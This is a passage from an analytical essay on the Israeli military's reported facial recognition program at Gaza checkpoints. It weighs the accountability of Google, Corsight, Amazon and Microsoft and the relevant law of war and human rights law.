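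Experiments on face matching give his argument some support. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a verdict on whether the two faces belonged to the same person, and this shifted their judgments whether they believed the verdict came from a computer or a human. So the problem may be less that people especially trust machines than that they struggle to judge two faces independently once they have been given an answer.

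Police work offers a more realistic test. Fussey and Murray observed London police using live facial recognition and published their findings in the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Officers reviewed 42 matches, rejected 16 and judged 26 credible enough to act on. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Their review clearly did some good, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were still the wrong people.

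A soldier in Gaza has more reason than a London constable to accept a match. He may fear that the person in front of him is armed, and letting a militant through could get people killed, while someone else suffers if the detention is wrongful. But Mahmoudi was making a prediction, and no researcher has published observations of how soldiers at these checkpoints handled matches. The officers who spoke to Frenkel described no rule for reviewing matches.

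In Abu Toha's case, a soldier who compared the two photographs would only have confirmed the match. To catch the error, someone had to open his file, check what evidence supported the accusation, and have the authority to release him if there was none. There was half an hour to do this while he knelt at the checkpoint. Instead, the interrogator told him to prove that he did not belong to Hamas. This demand treated the entry on the list as true until he disproved it.

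The military has published no error rate for the program. Frenkel reported that it picked out "hundreds" of people, but an error rate can't be calculated from that figure because nobody has said how many people the cameras scanned or how many of those detained turned out to have no connection to an armed group. Even a published rate could mislead if it covered only false matches, because Abu Toha's detention would then count as a success.

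## What the military, the companies and rights groups said, and what the law requires

When Frenkel asked about the program in March 2024, an army spokesman called the military's security and intelligence work necessary and said it tried hard to limit harm to "the uninvolved population". He would not discuss its capabilities. After the Amazon documents leaked in November 2026, the military told The Jerusalem Post that it would not discuss contracts or services related to its operations.

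Neither statement confirms or denies the program. An army at war has good reason to keep secret where its cameras are and what they can recognize. But the military could probably have said, without helping Hamas, how many people it detained after a match or how someone gets off the wanted list. To keep its promise to protect uninvolved people, the military has to know who they are, and it was wrong about Abu Toha.

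Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Frenkel that the program could lead to "a complete dehumanization of Palestinians", in which soldiers no longer saw them as individuals. This objection would hold even if every match were correct, though it is harder to test than a claim about errors. Abu Toha's account gives some idea of what Mahmoudi means. He held up his family's travel documents, but the soldier was interested only in his face. The military's statements don't address this objection.

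### Google Photos and Google's rules

A Google spokesman told Frenkel that Photos is a free consumer product that does not identify unknown people in pictures. That is true, and it is compatible with everything Frenkel reported, because the officers supplied the names themselves from their own database of known people.

Google's rules for Photos ban using the service to promote activities that cause "serious and immediate harm to people", according to The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software*. When The Intercept asked how this fitted with the military's "hit list", Google spokesperson Joshua Cruz declined to answer and repeated that Photos was a free product. He did not respond to further attempts to clarify the company's position.

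The rule may not have applied. An officer who sorts photographs in a private account is not promoting anything in the usual sense. Google could also have argued that questioning a suspect is not serious harm, though Abu Toha's account of his beating makes that hard to argue. Google made neither argument, so its users still don't know whether the rule covers this kind of use.

Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told The Intercept that whether this use of Google Photos broke Google's rule depended on how the company interpreted it. She said that this type of facial recognition surveillance undermines the rights to privacy, non-discrimination, expression and assembly, and that she expected Google to act immediately to end the use of Photos. Google employees in No Tech for Apartheid, a worker-led protest campaign, went further and demanded that the company drop Project Nimbus, its cloud contract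 with the Israeli government, and stop all activity that supports the government and military in Gaza.

The critics could also cite Google's own commitments. The company endorses the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call on companies to prevent or reduce harm linked to their products through business relationships, even if they did not contribute to it. Google has also said it supports a framework for technology companies in conflict zones, which recommends considering whether governments might use a product to locate, arrest and imprison someone. That is close to what Frenkel described. But neither document is binding, and Google might argue that an officer's use of a free account is not a business relationship.

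In 2024 Google's AI Principles still listed applications the company would not pursue, including surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms and any technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". But Google had earlier suggested that the principles applied only to "custom AI work". A spokesperson told Defense One in 2022 that this allowed the military to use its technology fairly broadly. On this reading, the principles never covered Google Photos, because it is an off-the-shelf product.

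Google dropped the list in February 2025. The revised principles instead commit the company to human oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights. Critics lost a specific promise they could hold Google to, though the change made little difference to Photos if the promise is read as narrowly as Google read it.

### Corsight's silence

Corsight declined to comment to Frenkel. It did not respond to The Verge, according to the copy of The Verge's article in the AI Incident Database.

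Biometric Update's *Wars prompt questions for facial recognition providers, and obscure the answers* lists questions Corsight could have cleared up, including whether the military hired it to find hostages or terrorists, and whether the mistaken identifications came from its software or from "terrified neighbors". The second question is whether the software made a false match or someone was listed without supporting evidence. Corsight might know how often its software made false matches, but it may know nothing about how people got onto the list.

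Tony Porter, Corsight's chief privacy officer and a former British surveillance camera commissioner, came closest to offering a defense. Byline Times' *Police Force Faces Backlash Over Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) quotes him as saying that the technology meets "the highest standards of fair use and transparency". His defense was general and did not address the reports about Gaza. The claim of transparency is also odd, given that Corsight would not discuss the Israeli military, its best-known reported customer.

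In the Byline Times article about Essex Police's use of the software, Rasha Abdul Rahim, a former director of Amnesty's technology program, called it "utterly shameful" for Britain to do business with the company. She also said police should explain why they need such technology and whether something less intrusive would do. Essex Police replied that its procurement was rigorous and competitive and had considered data protection and security, but did not address her objection to the supplier.

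The controversy may have hurt Corsight commercially. *Corsight’s crisis*, by the British campaign group Action on Armed Violence, lists several senior staff who had reportedly left since 2024. One of them, Ofer Ronen, did not reply to the group's request for comment. An anonymous investor told the group that no venture capital firm wants to be associated with technology seen as involved in human rights controversies. This is weak evidence that the Gaza controversy caused the departures, and the group also mentions a difficult market.

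### Amazon and the limits of "visibility"

Amazon's cloud division told the Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers and would not discuss customers without their consent, The Jerusalem Post reports. It also denied that Israeli soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices and said customers' visits there were routine.

The military department behind the upload of 3.5 million photographs reportedly notified Amazon about it. Cloud companies have good reason not to look at their customers' files, since few businesses would use a provider that did, but if the notice mentioned facial recognition, Amazon knew the purpose without opening any files. The notice is not public, so it is impossible to say how much Amazon knew.

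Truzman (2026), writing for the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting, defends the technology more directly than Amazon did. In *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool*, he points out that the Times report of wrongly flagged civilians was about the program that used Corsight and Google Photos. He is right that those errors are not evidence about Amazon's tool, Rekognition.

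Truzman also notes that Amazon advises public safety customers to use a threshold of at least 99% and have people review the results. He fairly criticizes the Guardian for an important omission: it did not report whether the military treated matches as leads to check or as grounds for detention. But Amazon's advice only protects people if the customer follows it, and a company that cannot see the customer's work cannot tell whether it does.

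### What a supplier can do

Google can close a consumer account that breaks its rules. It would first have to find the account, and the officers could then open another or switch to different software. Closing accounts might not have stopped the searches for long, but it would have made them less convenient and made clear what Google's rule meant. Google did not mention any attempt to find the accounts in its statements to Frenkel and The Intercept.

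Israel signed Project Nimbus, a multibillion-dollar cloud contract, with Google and Amazon in 2021. The Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* summarizes an investigation by The Intercept into Google's side of the deal. The contract reportedly gives Google "very limited visibility" into how Israel uses the services and limited power to monitor or interrupt them. An internal Google report had warned that Israel could use the services in ways linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank.

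León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an Asser Institute researcher who reviewed the documents, said Google knew the risk and would have limited ability to identify or reduce it. He thought this might make the company liable under domestic law. Google declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions. If the reporting is right, Google agreed to its lack of visibility into what the customer does, so it has a poor excuse for not knowing.

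Critics often discuss Nimbus and Google Photos together, but Frenkel did not report that the officers used Photos through Nimbus. If they used ordinary accounts, the limits in the Nimbus contract probably don't stop Google from closing those accounts. *Hey Google*, an appeal by the digital rights organization Access Now, asked Google's chief executive in an open letter of May 2024 to disclose how Israeli authorities use the company's technology and what the company had done to check for human rights risks. The appeal discusses Nimbus and military targeting systems but does not mention Photos.

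Microsoft's experience suggests that a cloud company can find out more than Amazon's answer implies. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). That August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

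On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had cut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit within Israel's defense ministry. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, explains that investigators examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Smith also thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

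Amazon presumably has similar business records. If its Nimbus terms resemble Google's, it may have less power to act on those records than Microsoft, which describes its relationship with the ministry as a standard commercial one, under terms it could enforce.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that, despite the cutoff, the company still provides the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. It also mentions public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, so Microsoft may have ended its part in the surveillance without reducing the surveillance itself. The cutoff concerned phone calls, and Microsoft announced no finding about facial recognition in Gaza.

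In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty, Access Now and others in a letter to Microsoft. According to the EFF, the groups asked the company to publish the investigation's findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses. Microsoft has published a summary and promised better checks before it signs national security contracts. The EFF had written again to Google and Amazon after the 2025 cutoff. It reported that neither had given a substantive answer and that Amazon had not acknowledged its request.

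### Forced scanning and the Geneva Convention

Company rules matter partly because the law of war is unclear about facial recognition. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which Israel has joined, protects civilians in the hands of an enemy power but does not mention biometric data.

Emelie Andersin, writing for the Lieber Institute, cites scholars who reach different conclusions. Alison Mitchell argues that the law of war does not seem to prohibit facial recognition directly. Marten Zwanenburg and Emily Crawford argue that particular rules may restrict or even forbid taking biometric data from certain protected people. Both views can be right, because the law can allow facial recognition in general and still forbid some uses of it.

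Andersin's own argument starts with Article 31, which forbids "physical or moral coercion" of people protected by the convention, especially to obtain information. Under the Red Cross commentary on the article, coercion includes indirect and hidden pressure. Palestinians fleeing south had to pass through the checkpoints, and soldiers reportedly used gunfire to make them move. Andersin argues that if biometric data counts as information, forcing people through a scan may be coercion to obtain it.

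One exception allows coercion when a necessary evacuation requires it. Andersin writes that the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and UN experts regarded Israel's evacuation order of 13 October 2023 as unlawful. If they were right, Israel could hardly rely on the exception.

The argument is plausible, but a judge might not accept that a face scan is information in this sense. Anyone can see a face on a public road, whereas Article 31 most obviously covers an interrogator who forces someone to talk. Another difficulty is that the program was secret. Abu Toha told Frenkel that he did not know Israel was capturing his face, so nobody pressured him to agree to a scan. But armed soldiers did order people to look their way, and the commentary's mention of hidden pressure supports Andersin's argument.

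Article 31 applies more clearly to what happened after the stop. Abu Toha says a man slapped him while demanding proof that he was not Hamas. If that is accurate, it looks much more like coercion to obtain information than the scan does. Article 31 would also apply more clearly if interrogators forced prisoners to name people for the list, but Frenkel does not report how they got the names.

Andersin also relies on Article 27, which entitles protected people to respect for their persons and honor. She suggests that this could include some protection of personal data. She draws an analogy with the convention on prisoners of war, where a newer Red Cross commentary recognizes that surveillance technology can affect a prisoner's right to respect. She presents this as an argument about how the law could develop.

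### The security case

Article 27 also allows the parties to a war to take measures of control and security that the war makes necessary. Israel could defend the program on this ground, although the military has not explained its legal reasoning in its statements to the press.

The practical case for a narrow search is fairly strong. After 7 October, Hamas could have moved hostages among the people fleeing south, and attackers could have left the north without uniforms or weapons. A quick check of faces might let soldiers detain fewer people than if they held every man of fighting age. Facial recognition can also help identify attackers. Truzman reports using Rekognition to help identify three men linked to the murder of Joshua Mollel at Kibbutz Nahal Oz on 7 October.

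The military would find it harder to show that the broader program Frenkel's sources described was necessary. It would have to explain why it needed to stop people who might merely know something, and why a neighbor's accusation was enough to list someone. It would also have to explain why it kept photographs of people it did not suspect, since looking for a hostage in a crowd does not require a permanent record of everyone in it.

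### Other law, and who has examined the program

Andersin also cites Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the protection of civilians. Israel is not a party to the treaty, so it is bound only by the rules that are also customary law, the unwritten law that applies to all states. One such rule is the principle of distinction, which requires armies to direct attacks only at military targets. This rule does not cover scanning or detaining people at a checkpoint.

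The principle of distinction would matter if the military used face matches to choose whom to attack. Andersin discusses Lavender, a system that reportedly scored each Palestinian from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. She warns that a false match could have grave consequences if it fed into such a system, but she cites no evidence that matches from the checkpoint program did.

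Human rights law may be more useful in a case like Abu Toha's. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel has joined, prohibits arbitrary detention and arbitrary interference with privacy. Israel maintains that the covenant does not apply outside its territory, but the International Court of Justice rejected that position in a 2004 advisory opinion. If the covenant applies, a court could consider whether an accusation with nothing in the file to support it justified two days in detention, without deciding whether facial recognition is lawful.

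Frenkel, Andersin and The Jerusalem Post's article on the Amazon documents mention no court, regulator or official inquiry that has examined the program. The military may have reviewed it internally without announcing the review. South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice is about the war as a whole and would not normally settle whether soldiers had grounds to detain a particular man at a checkpoint.

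The Nimbus contract might also make it harder for a foreign prosecutor to get records from the companies. According to the Asser Institute, The Intercept reported that the contract obliges Google to "stonewall criminal investigations by other nations" into how Israel uses its technology. A court could still order Google to hand over evidence, but the company would have to choose between obeying the order and honoring its contract with Israel.
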